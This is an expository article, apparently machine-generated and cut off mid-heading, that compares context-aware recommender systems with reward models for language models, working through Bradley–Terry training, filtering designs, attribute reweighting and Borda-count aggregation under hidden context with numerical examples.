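# What context-aware recommender systems teach about reward models that depend on the situation

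## Recommenders, reward models and what counts as context

A recommender system is software that predicts how much a person will like things they have not tried, such as films, books or restaurants, and suggests the most promising ones. A context-aware recommender system makes that prediction for a particular situation, because someone may want a different film when watching alone than when watching with two small children. A reward model does a related job for language models, the programs behind chatbots. It gives a candidate answer a score meant to track how much people would like it, and developers use the scores to train the language model or to choose among its answers. The better answer can also depend on who is asking and why. Recommender researchers have worked on this problem since at least the mid-2000s, and some people who build reward models have begun to borrow their tools.

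### A mostly empty table

In the most common formulation, as Adomavicius and Tuzhilin (2005), in *Incorporating Context into Recommender Systems Using Multidimensional Rating Estimation Methods*, put it, recommending comes down to estimating ratings for items a user has not seen. Picture a table with a row for every user and a column for every item. Adomavicius, Mobasher and colleagues (2011), in *Context-Aware Recommender Systems*, write it as a function:

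R : Users × Items → Ratings

The function is partial, meaning its values are known only where someone has left a rating, either explicitly (four stars) or through behaviour such as a purchase. Most cells in the table are blank. For example, with 10,000 users, 5,000 films and 50 ratings per user, 99% are empty. The recommender predicts the missing values.

Collaborative filtering predicts a user's missing ratings from other people's ratings. One version finds users whose past ratings resemble Ana's and averages their ratings of the film in question. Matrix factorisation, which became the dominant version, learns a short list of numbers, called latent factors, for every user and every item. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) gives the typical length as 20 to 100 numbers. To predict a missing rating, the system multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. If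 Ana's list is (0.9, 0.2) and the film's is (4, 1), the prediction is 3.6 + 0.2 = 3.8. Training adjusts the lists until the predictions match the known ratings, so nobody has to decide what the factors mean.

All this treats Ana as having one opinion of each item. Adomavicius and colleagues give the example of a customer who buys books for the children and books for work: what the customer liked on the first errand may have no predictive value at all on the second. Their remedy is a third input:

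R : Users × Items × Contexts → Ratings

Each record now has four parts: user, item, context and rating. The context consists of contextual factors, such as companion or time, and each factor takes one of several contextual conditions, such as "alone" or "weekend". A system can use the context to select the data before predicting, to adjust the prediction afterwards, or as an input to the predictor itself. Adding context makes the table much bigger. Four kinds of companion and three kinds of day make twelve contexts, so the 50 million cells above become 600 million, while the number of ratings stays the same. Adomavicius and colleagues point out that people rarely rate the same film again for each new occasion.

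A system can adapt to the context without adapting to the person, and vice versa. For example, a food app that suggests soup to everybody on cold days is context-aware but not personalized.

### From comparisons to scores

Reward models usually learn from comparisons instead of ratings. A rater sees a prompt and two answers, and picks one. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark that tests reward models on differing preferences, contains a convenient case: two answers about armed robbery, one terse and formal, the other casual and wordy. Suppose a reward model scores the formal answer 2.0 and the casual one 1.0. The Bradley–Terry model turns the two scores into a probability:

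P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the answers and r is the score. The gap is 1.0, and σ(1.0) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that raters will choose the formal answer 73% of the time.

Training compares that prediction with the rater's choice. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that choice, which is 0.31 for the formal answer and 1.31 for the casual one. Each training step changes the model's parameters to reduce the average loss. The gradient of the loss with respect to the reward gap is almost three times as large in magnitude when the rater picks the casual answer (0.73 against 0.27). *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. The model is normally a language model with a small extra layer that outputs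 a single number, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

The probability depends only on the gap between the two scores, so scores of 102 and 101 would give the same 73%. A star rating can record that Ana enjoys every film less when she is tired, but a comparison cannot, because lowering both scores equally leaves the gap unchanged. A situation affects comparison data only when it changes how far one answer is ahead of the other. This limitation matters little for choosing between answers.

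A reward model can be wrong when the situation changes the gap between two answers but isn't recorded. RMGAP pairs the formal answer with a request for a precise legal definition, and the casual one with a request to explain the crime at a community safety workshop for teenagers. Suppose raters prefer the formal answer 90% of the time in the legal setting and 20% of the time in the workshop, the two settings are equally common, and the recorded prompt is just "What is armed robbery?" The best available prediction is then that raters prefer the formal answer 55% of the time, a gap of 0.2. A model that learns this gap fits its data well but is wrong in both settings, where the correct gaps are +2.2 and −1.4.

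*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) describes the same collapse across people, in which one reward function fitted to everyone's choices turns their differing preferences into a generic one. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind may not help. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in their survey of preference learning, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, cite a result that choices between two answers cannot reveal the mix of hidden rater types, and that rankings of three or more answers are necessary. That result concerns types of people, but unrecorded situations presumably pose the same difficulty because they are also hidden variables that affect choices.

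Once a reward model exists, there are two standard ways to use it on the policy, the language model that the scores are meant to improve. Best-of-N leaves the policy alone: it generates N answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) changes the policy itself. Raheja and Pochhi set out the usual three stages: developers fine-tune a language model on good demonstrations, train a reward model on comparisons, then train the policy to maximise

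E[ r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) ]

The second term penalises the policy π for moving away from the model it started as, π_ref. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far it has moved, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The ideal solution multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/β) and rescales. If the two armed-robbery answers start out equally likely and β is 0.5, the one-point gap in reward multiplies the odds of the formal answer by e², about 7.4. The policy then gives the formal answer 88% of the time it gives either, although raters preferred it only 73% of the time. With β below 1, optimisation exaggerates whatever preference the reward model has learned, including one averaged over situations that should have been treated separately.

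Learned reward models are now one of several sources of reward. For mathematics and code, developers can often check an answer against a known solution. For open-ended tasks, they increasingly use rubrics, which are lists of explicit criteria that a language model marks one at a time. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes all three sources. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) notes that preference-based reward models apply almost anywhere but need preference data and can be opaque, while automatic checks are reliable but need outcomes that a program can check.

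### Two views of context

So far "context" has meant a column in a table. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About Context* (2004), the computer scientist Paul Dourish argued that this misunderstands what context is. He was writing about ubiquitous computing, which puts computers into everyday objects and rooms, and found that engineers in that field made four assumptions about context: it is information that a system can encode; designers can say in advance what belongs to it; what belongs to it does not vary from one occasion to the next; and it is separate from the activity that takes place within it. Dourish called this the representational view.

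The alternative, the interactional view, denies each of the four. On this view, something is context only when it is relevant to some activity. The boundaries of context shift as the activity proceeds and are particular to each occasion, and the people involved produce the context by what they do. Dourish's example is a conversation. Its location is background until one of the speakers remarks that the spot is too public and suggests moving. The location then becomes the topic, and a system could not have used a list drawn up beforehand to predict when that would happen.

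Recommender research mostly took the representational view. Adomavicius and colleagues noted this in 2011 and focused on that view themselves, understandably, since a function needs specified inputs. They acknowledged that the designer must choose the factors beforehand, and that it is hard to know, for instance, whether a diner's clothes are relevant to the choice of restaurant. The field's most cited definition of context, "any information that can be used to characterize the situation of an entity", is almost identical to one that Dourish had cited as an example of the representational view.

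Research since then has been more mixed, at least as classified in Mateos and Bellogín's *A Systematic Literature Review of Recent Advances on Context-Aware Recommender Systems*, which covers 90 studies published from 2014 to 2024. About 26% took only the representational view, 19% took only the interactional view, and 56% combined them. But the review applies the interactional label generously. Its example is a system that uses the season and the user's position in a sequence of purchases. A designer can specify both of those in advance, so Dourish would probably have called them representational.

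Language models fit the interactional view better than film recommenders do because they normally work in conversation, the setting Dourish used as an example. Suppose someone asks about the right dose of a painkiller and mentions four messages later that the patient is a dog. The model receives that fact without a "species" column because the conversation so far is part of its input. This is an advantage over the table, since nobody has to list the factors in advance. However, it doesn't determine which earlier statements matter to the present answer, or supply what the user never said.

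### Where the situation reaches a language model

The most obvious place to find context is the request itself, as with the teenagers' workshop. The conversation leading up to the request also provides context. So does the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that whoever deploys the model places before the conversation. According to the legal-affairs outlet Lawfare, these instructions generally specify the tone and the intended and unintended purposes. A product may also store a profile of the user and insert parts of it.

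The last kind of context is the deployment setting, which includes whose product this is and what it is for. The text of a question will not show whether it came through a homework helper for children or a law firm's research tool. In its published guidance for its Claude models, Anthropic distinguishes between itself, the operators who build products on its models, and the end users. It also notes that its more specific guidelines often contain context that Claude lacks by default. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* includes a promise about system messages for first-party deployments such as ChatGPT.

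The literature often confuses context with lasting personal taste. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) lists cultural background, personal values, expertise and situational context as reasons why people judge the same output differently. The first three stay with a person from one request to the next, while the situation can change. Many "personalised" reward models are models of taste. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025), for example, learns a shared set of features, each a possible criterion for judging an answer, and a separate set of weights for each person. A lawyer's weights stay the same whether the lawyer is drafting a brief or talking to a daughter's class. The situation can affect the reward only if the prompt, which the features take as an input, includes it.

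A stored profile is hard to classify as either taste or situation, because it consists of choices that a person made in earlier situations. Including a profile in the input also doesn't guarantee that a reward model will use those choices. In *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026), researchers swapped the chosen and rejected answers in the past preference pairs they gave to reward models, and the predictions seldom changed. The models did use the history, but they may have relied on easier cues, such as what the user had asked about before.

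### Where the two problems match and where they part

*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) explicitly draws the parallel with recommenders. It starts from a table of users by items, where an "item" is a prompt together with an answer, and assumes that a small number of shared patterns accounts for most of the table. It then writes each person's rewards as a weighted mix of those patterns, which is matrix factorisation fitted to comparisons. The parallel in *LoRe* covers users and items, and the rows below extend it to context.

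| In a recommender | In a reward model |
|---|---|
| User | Person who asks, or who rates the answers |
| Item, such as a film | Candidate answer to a prompt |
| Rating | Choice between two answers |
| Contextual factor (companion) | Some aspect of the situation, described in words or left out |
| Contextual condition (with children) | What the description says ("for a workshop with teenagers") |
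| Empty cell | Answer nobody has compared in that situation |
| List of suggestions | Answer picked by best-of-N, or a retrained policy |

The match is good enough to be useful, but it fails in three places.

A film stays in the catalogue and collects ratings for years, but a language model may produce a given answer only once, so almost every answer is like a new film with no ratings. Bose and colleagues put the number of possible items at the vocabulary size raised to the power of the text length. Even at the low end of their ranges, 32,000 tokens (word fragments) and a length of 2,048, that number has more than 9,000 digits, so no system can learn a separate list of factors for each item. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) presents one solution. It factorises the table of users by answer pairs, much as a recommender would, then trains a network to reproduce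 the resulting values from the text, so that the network can also score answers that were never in the table.

Reward models receive context as open-ended language, while a recommender might list "with children" as one of four menu entries. A prompt can specify teenagers, a safety workshop, a nervous audience and ten minutes to fill, and the same details can be worded in many ways, which is why RMGAP adds two paraphrases to each of its prompts. The reward model has the advantage of starting out as a language model, so it may handle new descriptions. But a recommender's designers can count their empty cells, while free text has no full list of situations against which to measure the data's coverage.

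The third difference is that developers optimise the policy against the reward model's score. A recommender chooses from an existing catalogue, and a bad prediction usually does little harm. Training a policy means searching for answers that score well, and the search can settle on kinds of answers that raters never compared. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that these gaps in the data become important at this stage, and the optimised policy can also change which comparisons people make later. If a reward model has wrongly learned that anything about teenagers calls for a casual tone, the policy will learn to be casual with a lawyer who asks about juvenile sentencing, and the next round of raters may have only casual answers to choose between.

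## Using context before, after or inside the prediction

Adomavicius and colleagues named three ways a recommender can use context: before the prediction (pre-filtering), after it (post-filtering) or inside it (contextual modeling). Suppose Ana wants a film to watch with the children on Saturday, and the system has ratings tagged with companion and day. All three designs use these ratings to produce a ranked list of films, but they fail in different ways.

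### Pre-filtering and item splitting

Pre-filtering throws away every rating from another context. The remaining ratings form an ordinary table of users by films, and any ordinary recommender can predict the missing ones. The predictions for Ana then use only ratings people gave after watching with children at a weekend.

Filtering by context typically fails because it leaves too little data. With twelve contexts, a user who has rated 50 films has about four ratings in each, which is very few for finding users with similar taste. One remedy is to use a wider filter. *Experimental evaluation of context-dependent collaborative filtering using item splitting* (Baltrunas and Ricci, 2013) describes an early method called Reduction Based, which considers broad segments of the data, such as all weekend viewings in a cinema. It trains a model on each segment and uses the segment only if that model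 beats one trained on all the data. This takes a lot of computation because the number of possible segments grows exponentially with the number of contextual conditions.

Baltrunas and Ricci's own method, item splitting, is cheaper and more selective. It takes the items one at a time. For each contextual condition, it divides an item's ratings into those given under that condition and all the others, then measures how far the two groups differ. One of their measures is the t statistic:

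t = |μ₁ − μ₂| / √(s₁/n₁ + s₂/n₂)

Here μ is a group's mean rating, s its variance and n the number of ratings in it. If the best split scores above a threshold, the method replaces the original item with two fictitious ones, such as "the beach in summer" and "the beach in winter". Otherwise the item stays whole. An ordinary recommender then runs on the altered table.

Suppose a beach has ten summer ratings averaging 4.5 and ten winter ratings averaging 2.7, each set with a variance of 0.8. Then t is 1.8 / 0.4 = 4.5, which is above the threshold of 4 that Baltrunas and Ricci used, so the beach becomes two items. With only five ratings in each season and the same averages and variances, t would be about 3.2 and the beach would remain one item. Item splitting keeps all the ratings, unlike exact pre-filtering, so Ana's winter ratings still help to estimate her latent factors when the system predicts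 what she will like in summer.

Baltrunas and Ricci tested item splitting on 1,464 film ratings from 84 college students. It reduced the average error of matrix factorisation by 9%, compared with 7.8% for the reduction-based method, even though only 58 of the 192 films had enough ratings to split. However, one of the five factors they counted as context was how warmly the student would recommend the film to a friend. That is almost a second rating, and a real system wouldn't have it before the student saw the film, so the gain from true context may be smaller.

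Item splitting helps little when context has little effect on ratings. On a larger set of 221,000 ratings, with the user's age and gender as a proxy for context, splitting the most promising 1% of films reduced the overall error by 0.1%, and splitting more films increased it. Baltrunas and Ricci also built artificial datasets in which they controlled how many ratings the context changed. On these, item splitting improved precision once the context affected about a quarter of the ratings.

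### Post-filtering

Post-filtering works in the opposite order. An ordinary recommender makes its predictions from all the ratings, ignoring context, and a second step corrects them. Panniello, Tuzhilin and Gorgoglione, in *Comparing Context-Aware Recommender Systems in Terms of Accuracy and Diversity*, tested two rules for the second step. Both use a user's neighbours, the people whose past choices are most similar, to estimate the probability that user i will choose item j in context c:

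P_c(i, j) = (neighbours who chose j in context c) / (all neighbours)

The first rule, Filter, drops any item whose probability is below a threshold. The second, Weight, multiplies the predicted rating r by the probability:

r′ = r × P_c(i, j)

Suppose Ana has ten neighbours, and the ordinary recommender predicts that she would give a thriller 4 and a cartoon 3. Three of the neighbours have watched the thriller with children, and eight have watched the cartoon with children. Weight turns the thriller's 4 into 1.2 (4 × 0.3) and the cartoon's 3 into 2.4 (3 × 0.8), so the cartoon now ranks first. Filter removes the thriller if the threshold is 0.5, but if the threshold is 0.2 it keeps both films and the thriller stays first.

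A weakness of both rules is that the probability reflects an item's popularity as well as its suitability for the context. If only one neighbour has seen an obscure cartoon, and watched it with delighted children, its probability is still 0.1, lower than the thriller's. The estimate is also unreliable when few neighbours have chosen anything in the current context.

### Contextual modeling

In contextual modeling, the context is an input to the predictor, so the output is already a prediction for this user, this item and this context. Panniello and his co-authors gave each user a separate profile for each context, then looked for neighbours among the profiles. The nearest neighbour of Ana-with-children might be another user's with-children profile or another user's alone profile, and it need not be Ana-alone. In the simplest of their four versions, Mdl1, neighbours can come from any context.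 The other three, Mdl2 to Mdl4, use different quotas to spread the neighbours across contexts.

Some other contextual models give a classifier the context, such as "with children", as one more attribute to learn from. Others learn latent factors for contexts as well as for users and items. All of them can use ratings from other contexts when those ratings are informative, which exact pre-filtering can't do. But they are also more complicated, so they may overfit by learning accidents of a small dataset as if they were preferences.

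### Three shops and no overall winner

Panniello, Tuzhilin and colleagues (2009) had already compared pre-filtering and post-filtering in *Experimental Comparison of Pre- vs. Post-filtering Approaches in Context-Aware Recommender Systems* and found neither clearly better. The later, larger comparison added contextual modeling and used three shopping datasets.

In the first dataset, 556 students browsed Amazon for four months and made 31,925 simulated purchases. At the start of each session they said whether they were shopping for themselves or for a gift, and then, more specifically, for what purpose or for whom. The second dataset came from a European electronics shop and had about 1,500 customers and 10,000 purchases after cleaning. The context was the time of year, which the shop's chief executive divided into summer and winter, each with a holiday and a non-holiday part. The third came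 from a comics shop with 5,000 customers and 50,000 purchases, where the context was the section of the website (clothing, DVDs, miniseries or special issues).

The datasets differed greatly in sparsity. In the student data, 52% of the table's cells were empty without context and 71% with it. The figures were 82% and 86% for electronics, and 98% and 99% for comics. For the students, "item" presumably meant a category of product, since 31,925 purchases can fill 48% of the cells only if the table has at most about 120 columns. The students also bought the most varied goods, and the comics customers the least varied.

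Panniello and colleagues measured accuracy by precision (the share of recommended items that the customer went on to choose), recall (the share of chosen items that the system had recommended) and the F-measure, which combines the two as a harmonic mean. They measured diversity by how evenly the recommendations spread over product categories, averaging three indices. One of them, Simpson's index, is

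D = (1 − Σpᵢ²) / (1 − 1/k)

where pᵢ is the share of recommendations in category i and k is the number of categories. D is 0 if everything comes from one category and 1 if the spread is even. Four categories with shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% give 0.64.

They tested each method on two tasks, recommending every good item and recommending only the top four, and used both coarse and fine versions of the context where the data allowed, for ten conditions in total. The F-measures for the first task, in percent, were as follows:

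| Data and context | Exact pre-filtering | Filter | Weight | Best contextual model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, coarse | 42.3 | 47.5 | 39.9 | 47.9 |
| Students, fine | 26.2 | 36.8 | 21.9 | 26.3 |
| Electronics, coarse | 33.6 | 39.5 | 28.1 | 45.4 |
| Electronics, fine | 30.8 | 33.5 | 22.9 | 36.3 |
| Comics | 41.5 | 54.1 | 6.4 | 50.3 |

In each of the ten conditions, either Filter or a contextual model performed best. Filter was clearly best on the students' fine contexts, and a contextual model was best in every electronics condition. On comics, Filter's lead over the best contextual model was not statistically significant. Panniello and colleagues say Filter succeeds because it uses the whole table for the first prediction, which helps when each context has little data. Filter may also have done well on comics for a simpler reason. The section of the website largely determines what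 a customer can buy there, so it is easy to improve predictions by dropping whatever nobody buys in that section.

Of the two post-filtering rules, Filter was weak on diversity and Weight on accuracy. On the comics data, Filter scored 48% for diversity and Weight 90%, but only 3% of Weight's recommendations were right. In most conditions, methods that ranked higher on accuracy tended to rank lower on diversity. When Panniello and colleagues standardised the two measures and averaged them, a contextual model scored highest in nine of the ten conditions and exact pre-filtering in the other. They concluded that no method was always best and that some contextual modeling methods were a "reliable 'best bet'".

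That conclusion is slightly weaker because the comparison included four contextual modeling methods, two post-filtering methods and only one pre-filtering method, and an approach with more methods has more chances to produce the top score. Still, Mdl1 alone had a higher F-measure than exact pre-filtering in nine of the ten conditions, though in three of those the lead was under one percentage point.

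### Films, phones and a simple post-filter

Results for films were similarly mixed. In *Context-Aware Movie Recommendations*, Campos, Fernández-Tobías and colleagues (2013) collected 481 ratings of 174 films from 67 people, who also said when and with whom they would prefer to watch each film. The task was to predict the exact star rating, from one to five.

Exact pre-filtering shows how misleading an accuracy score can be. When it filtered by both time and companion, it found so few matching ratings that it fell back on the dataset's average, 3.83, which counts as four stars. It therefore got only the four-star ratings right. These made up 44.7% of the ratings, so its accuracy was 44.7%, slightly better than the 43.7% the same algorithm got without context. Its area under the curve (AUC) was only 0.46, while guessing would score 0.5.

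A random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, reached the highest accuracy, 47.8%, using only film genres and the users' taste in genres. Adding time and companion lowered its accuracy to 45.5%, a difference of 11 ratings out of 481. Item splitting with matrix factorisation gained about one percentage point from the same two factors. The post-filter, a variant of Filter that subtracts half a star from unsuitable films instead of dropping them, gained 0.4 points from time and lost 0.4 from companion. Campos and colleagues found no single best design or contextual factor, and the dataset could hardly have revealed one with differences this small. They suggest that extra factors hurt accuracy by leaving less data for pre-filtering and making the classifiers more likely to overfit.

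Five years later a simple post-filter did win. Zheng (2018), in *Context-Aware Mobile Recommendation by a Novel Post-Filtering Approach*, replaced the probability with a deviation, the average amount by which neighbours rate the item higher or lower in this context than they do in general:

r′ = r + Dev(i, j, c)

If the ordinary prediction for a museum is 3.5 and similar tourists rate it 0.8 higher in the rain, the prediction for a rainy day is 4.3. An obscure museum isn't penalised, because the adjustment depends on how ratings change, not on how many people went. If a similar tourist hasn't rated the museum in exactly this context, Zheng's improved version estimates the rating from similar contexts.

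On two mobile datasets, one of app use and one of tourist attractions, this rule beat both a splitting method and a contextual model based on matrix factorisation. Zheng adds that the contextual model does better on some other datasets. The studies suggest that the details of a method can matter as much as the stage at which it uses context. Panniello and colleagues say much the same about post-filtering. In their earlier experiments, a good version of it was the best method they tried, while a poor version could be the worst.

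### The same three designs for reward models

None of these experiments involved language models, so the counterparts below are an inference from the recommender designs.

The counterpart of pre-filtering is a separate reward model for each setting. A developer sorts the comparisons by where they came from, trains one reward model on legal research and another on children's homework, and uses whichever fits the product. But some preferences, such as the preference for correct facts, hold in every setting, and each model has to learn them from only a fraction of the data. A counterpart of item splitting would avoid some of this waste. Because individual answers seldom recur, the developer would test each kind of request instead, and separate its comparisons by setting only if raters' choices differ between settings. Comparisons of crime explanations might be separated this way, while those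 for arithmetic might stay together.

The counterpart of post-filtering is to score answers with a general reward model and then adjust the scores for the situation. The Filter method carries over easily as a veto, for example on gory detail in a product for children, but the Weight method does not, because reward scores have no fixed zero. Suppose the formal answer about armed robbery scores 2.0 and the casual one 1.0, and their suitability for the teenagers' workshop is 0.3 and 0.8. Multiplying each score by its suitability gives 0.6 and 0.8, so the casual answer wins. Subtracting 10 from both original scores doesn't change any of the reward model's predictions, but the products become −2.4 and −7.2, so the formal answer wins.

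Adding a correction avoids this problem. The reward model that wasn't given the setting scored the formal answer 0.2 higher. Adding 2.0 to that gap for legal work and subtracting 1.6 for the workshop gives the right gaps, +2.2 and −1.4. But the correction has to depend on some quality of the answers, such as formality, because adding the same amount to both scores would leave the gap unchanged. The developer therefore needs to know which qualities each answer has and how much each quality matters in the situation.

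Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, measured these two things separately. They studied LLM judges, which are language models asked to pick the better of two answers, and collected verdicts from 21 of them on 50,013 pairs of answers from 17 datasets. They also asked each judge which answer had more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity, correctness and detail. For each judge they then fitted weights that predict the overall verdict from the attribute judgments:

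P(A preferred) ≈ σ(b + w · d)

d records which answer has more of each attribute, w holds the weights and b is a constant. In the armed-robbery case, suppose the formal answer is more precise (+1) and less accessible (−1). Weights of 2.5 on precision and 0.3 on accessibility give the legal gap of +2.2. Weights of 0.4 and 1.8 give the workshop gap of −1.4. The attribute judgments are the same in both settings, and only the weights differ.

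Judges who disagreed about which answer was better often agreed about how the answers compared on individual attributes. When two judges chose different winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons, against 91.9% when they chose the same winner. For example, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over two home workout plans. All 19 found the second plan more specific, and all 18 who gave a consistent judgment found the first more insightful. Agreement was weaker on some attributes that matter a lot, though. Judges who chose different winners agreed on factual accuracy only 64% of the time, so disagreements aren't purely about how much weight each attribute deserves.

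Cao and colleagues then kept the attribute judgments fixed and learned new weights for each dataset from its own preference labels. Average agreement with held-out labels rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, and all 21 judges improved. On four judges, they compared this reweighting with fine-tuning, which retrains part of the judge. With 256 labels per dataset, reweighting was better on all four. On Qwen3.5-9B, it reached 70.8%, while fine-tuning reached 66.4%, slightly below the original model. With all the training labels, fine-tuning was better on three of the four, including Qwen3.5-9B, where it reached 73.5% and reweighting reached 71.6%.

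This supports reweighting by situation only indirectly, because the weights varied by dataset rather than by situation. The datasets did have different standards, since longer answers tended to win in one and lose in another. But a single set of weights per dataset cannot change from one request to the next. Cao and colleagues think this limitation may explain why fine-tuning outperformed their approach when there was more data, and they propose weights that depend on context as a next step. ArmoRM, a 2024 reward model that they cite, had already combined several scores with such weights.

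The counterpart of contextual modeling is a single reward model that reads a description of the situation along with the prompt and the answer.

### When each design should work best

The recommender results suggest when a developer should prefer each design, although applying them to reward models is again inference. The first thing to look at is probably the number of comparisons per situation. Sparsity is a less useful guide, because almost every answer is new and a reward model generalises from the text.

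Separate reward models should work best for a few broad settings, where each setting has plenty of comparisons and preferences differ between settings on most requests. Exact pre-filtering was never the most accurate method in the three shops, and on the students' purchases its F-measure fell from 42% to 26% when the context was defined more finely. A company with two products and many raters for each might do well with one model per product, but a separate model for each of twenty kinds of customer would probably repeat the failure on the film data.

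Adjusting a general score should suit many narrow situations with a few hundred labels each. When the students' contexts became finer, Filter lost 11 points, while the best contextual model lost 22. The result with 256 labels in *JudgeProfile* also supports this approach. It relies on the general judgments staying true in the new situation. If a paragraph is clear to a lawyer but baffles a thirteen-year-old, putting more weight on clarity won't help, because the judgment of clarity is wrong for the thirteen-year-old. Filter's recommendations were also narrow, which is a reason to use vetoes sparingly where a developer wants varied answers.

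A reward model that takes the context as input should do best when it has many comparisons spread over overlapping situations, so that what it learns about one audience of teenagers helps with another. It could also handle the clarity problem, because the situation can change both how it scores an attribute and how much that attribute counts. To do this, it needs training data that records the situation and includes cases where changing the situation changes which answer is preferred.

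## Reward models that take the situation as an input

Most reward models get no description of the situation, so training has to combine choices made in different situations into one score per answer. The rule it uses to combine them shows how much the missing description matters.

### What training does when the situation is missing

In the armed-robbery example, the formal answer should score 2.2 higher than the other answer in the legal setting and 1.4 lower in the workshop. Those gaps average +0.4, but the reward model that wasn't given the setting learned a gap of +0.2. The two numbers differ because the model learned from how often raters chose each answer, and their choices don't record how strongly an answer was preferred.

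Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out the general rule. They use "hidden context" for anything that affects raters' choices but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the setting, the date, the rater's identity or the instructions the rater was following. They proved that Bradley–Terry training then ranks answers by their Borda count, a quantity from voting theory:

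BC(a) = average of P(a preferred to b) over the other answers b

The proof rests on what happens at the best fit, where no small change to any score reduces the loss. For every answer a, this requires

Σ σ(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ P(a preferred to b), summing over the other answers b

The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for a, and the right side is the number in the data. A higher score always means more predicted wins, so ranking answers by score gives the same order as ranking them by wins. The theorem assumes that raters compare every pair equally often, that data is unlimited and that the model can give any answer any score.

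Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users are in this group, and mentioning the grant lowers the answer's usefulness by 1 point for each of them but raises it by 10 points for everyone else. Mentioning it then raises average usefulness by 1.2 points (0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1). But in 80% of the comparisons, users prefer the answer that omits the grant, so the reward model scores that answer higher.

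With two answers, the Borda count simply follows the majority. With three or more, it can go against both the majority and the average. Suppose three answers have these utilities (points of usefulness) in two hidden situations, and raters always choose the more useful answer:

| Answer | Situation 1 (60%) | Situation 2 (40%) | Average utility | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 6.0 | 0.60 |
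| B | 1 | 2 | 1.4 | 0.70 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.20 |

Answer A beats answer B in 60% of comparisons and has by far the highest average, but the reward model ranks B first because B always beats answer C. Without C in the data, A would rank first. The ranking of two answers can therefore depend on which other answers the developer included.

If the two columns are groups of people instead of situations, the first group also has a reason to lie. By claiming to prefer C to B, its members would lower B's count to 0.4 and move A into first place. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters could influence a reward model this way.

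The Borda count can be a reasonable rule. If hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer, the Borda count and the average utility usually give the same order. Ignoring the strength of preferences also limits the influence of a small group with extreme views. The case for the Borda count is weaker when the hidden variable is the situation, since a model that knew the situation wouldn't need a compromise. More data of the same kind won't solve the problem, because Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from pairwise choices with hidden context.

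The problem also appeared in real data. In Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dataset, raters picked the more helpful answer in some comparisons and the less harmful one in others, but an ordinary reward model's input doesn't include the instruction they followed. The test used jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A reward model trained only on the helpfulness half scored the harmful answer above a safe one 52% of the time, compared with 4% for one trained on the harmlessness half and 25% for one trained on both.

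Their remedy was a reward model that gives each answer a range of scores, which is wide where the training labels conflict. Ranking answers by the bottom of the range cut the 25% to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell by only two points. This helps when a developer wants to avoid contested answers, but it doesn't help a model choose between the formal and casual explanations of armed robbery, because both are good answers and the choice depends on the setting.

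### Two sources of error

*Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) proposes making the context explicit by first identifying the situation, or the range of situations, a prompt could have come from, and then judging the answers within each one.

Let p(z) be the probability that the prompt came from situation z, and let Δ_z be the true gap between two answers in that situation. The overall gap is

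Δ = Σ p(z) Δ_z

A reward model has its own estimates of both quantities, p̂(z) and Δ̂_z, and its overall gap Δ̂ is Σ p̂(z) Δ̂_z. Subtracting one total from the other, then adding and subtracting Σ p(z) Δ̂_z, gives

Δ − Δ̂ = Σ p(z) (Δ_z − Δ̂_z) + Σ Δ̂_z (p(z) − p̂(z))

The absolute value of a sum is never larger than the sum of the absolute values, so

|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ Σ p(z) |Δ_z − Δ̂_z| + Σ |Δ̂_z| |p(z) − p̂(z)|

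The first term is the error from misjudging the answers within a situation. The second is the error from misjudging which situation applies.

Suppose a prompt has a 0.7 chance of coming from legal research, where the formal answer should score 2 points higher than the casual one, and a 0.3 chance of coming from a workshop, where it should score 1 point lower. The true average gap is 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 1 = 1.1 in favor of the formal answer. A model with the correct gaps but probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8 gets 0.2 × 2 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.4, so it scores the casual answer higher. Its error is 1.5, all from the second term (2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5), because only the probabilities are wrong.

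Suppose another model has the right probabilities but ignores the setting and predicts a lead of 2 in both settings. Its total is 2.0, an error of 0.9, all from the first term. It ranks the right answer higher overall, but it will rank the wrong one higher whenever it scores answers for a workshop, even if the prompt mentions the workshop.

The bound is only an upper limit, since errors can cancel, and it doesn't prove that adding context helps. A more detailed description of the context makes answers easier to judge but is itself harder to guess. At the extreme, the description could include the preferred answer, and guessing the context would then be as hard as the original problem. Pitis and colleagues expect useful descriptions to have an intermediate level of detail. They argue that if a model judges answers well when given the context, developers might do better to pay raters to specify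 contexts than to collect additional ambiguous comparisons.

The calculation averages score gaps, whereas ordinary training counts wins. A developer with separate scores for each situation can also combine them by another rule. But Bradley–Terry gaps come from how consistently raters choose, so they reflect what is at stake for a user only if higher stakes make choices more consistent.

### Pairs whose preference reverses

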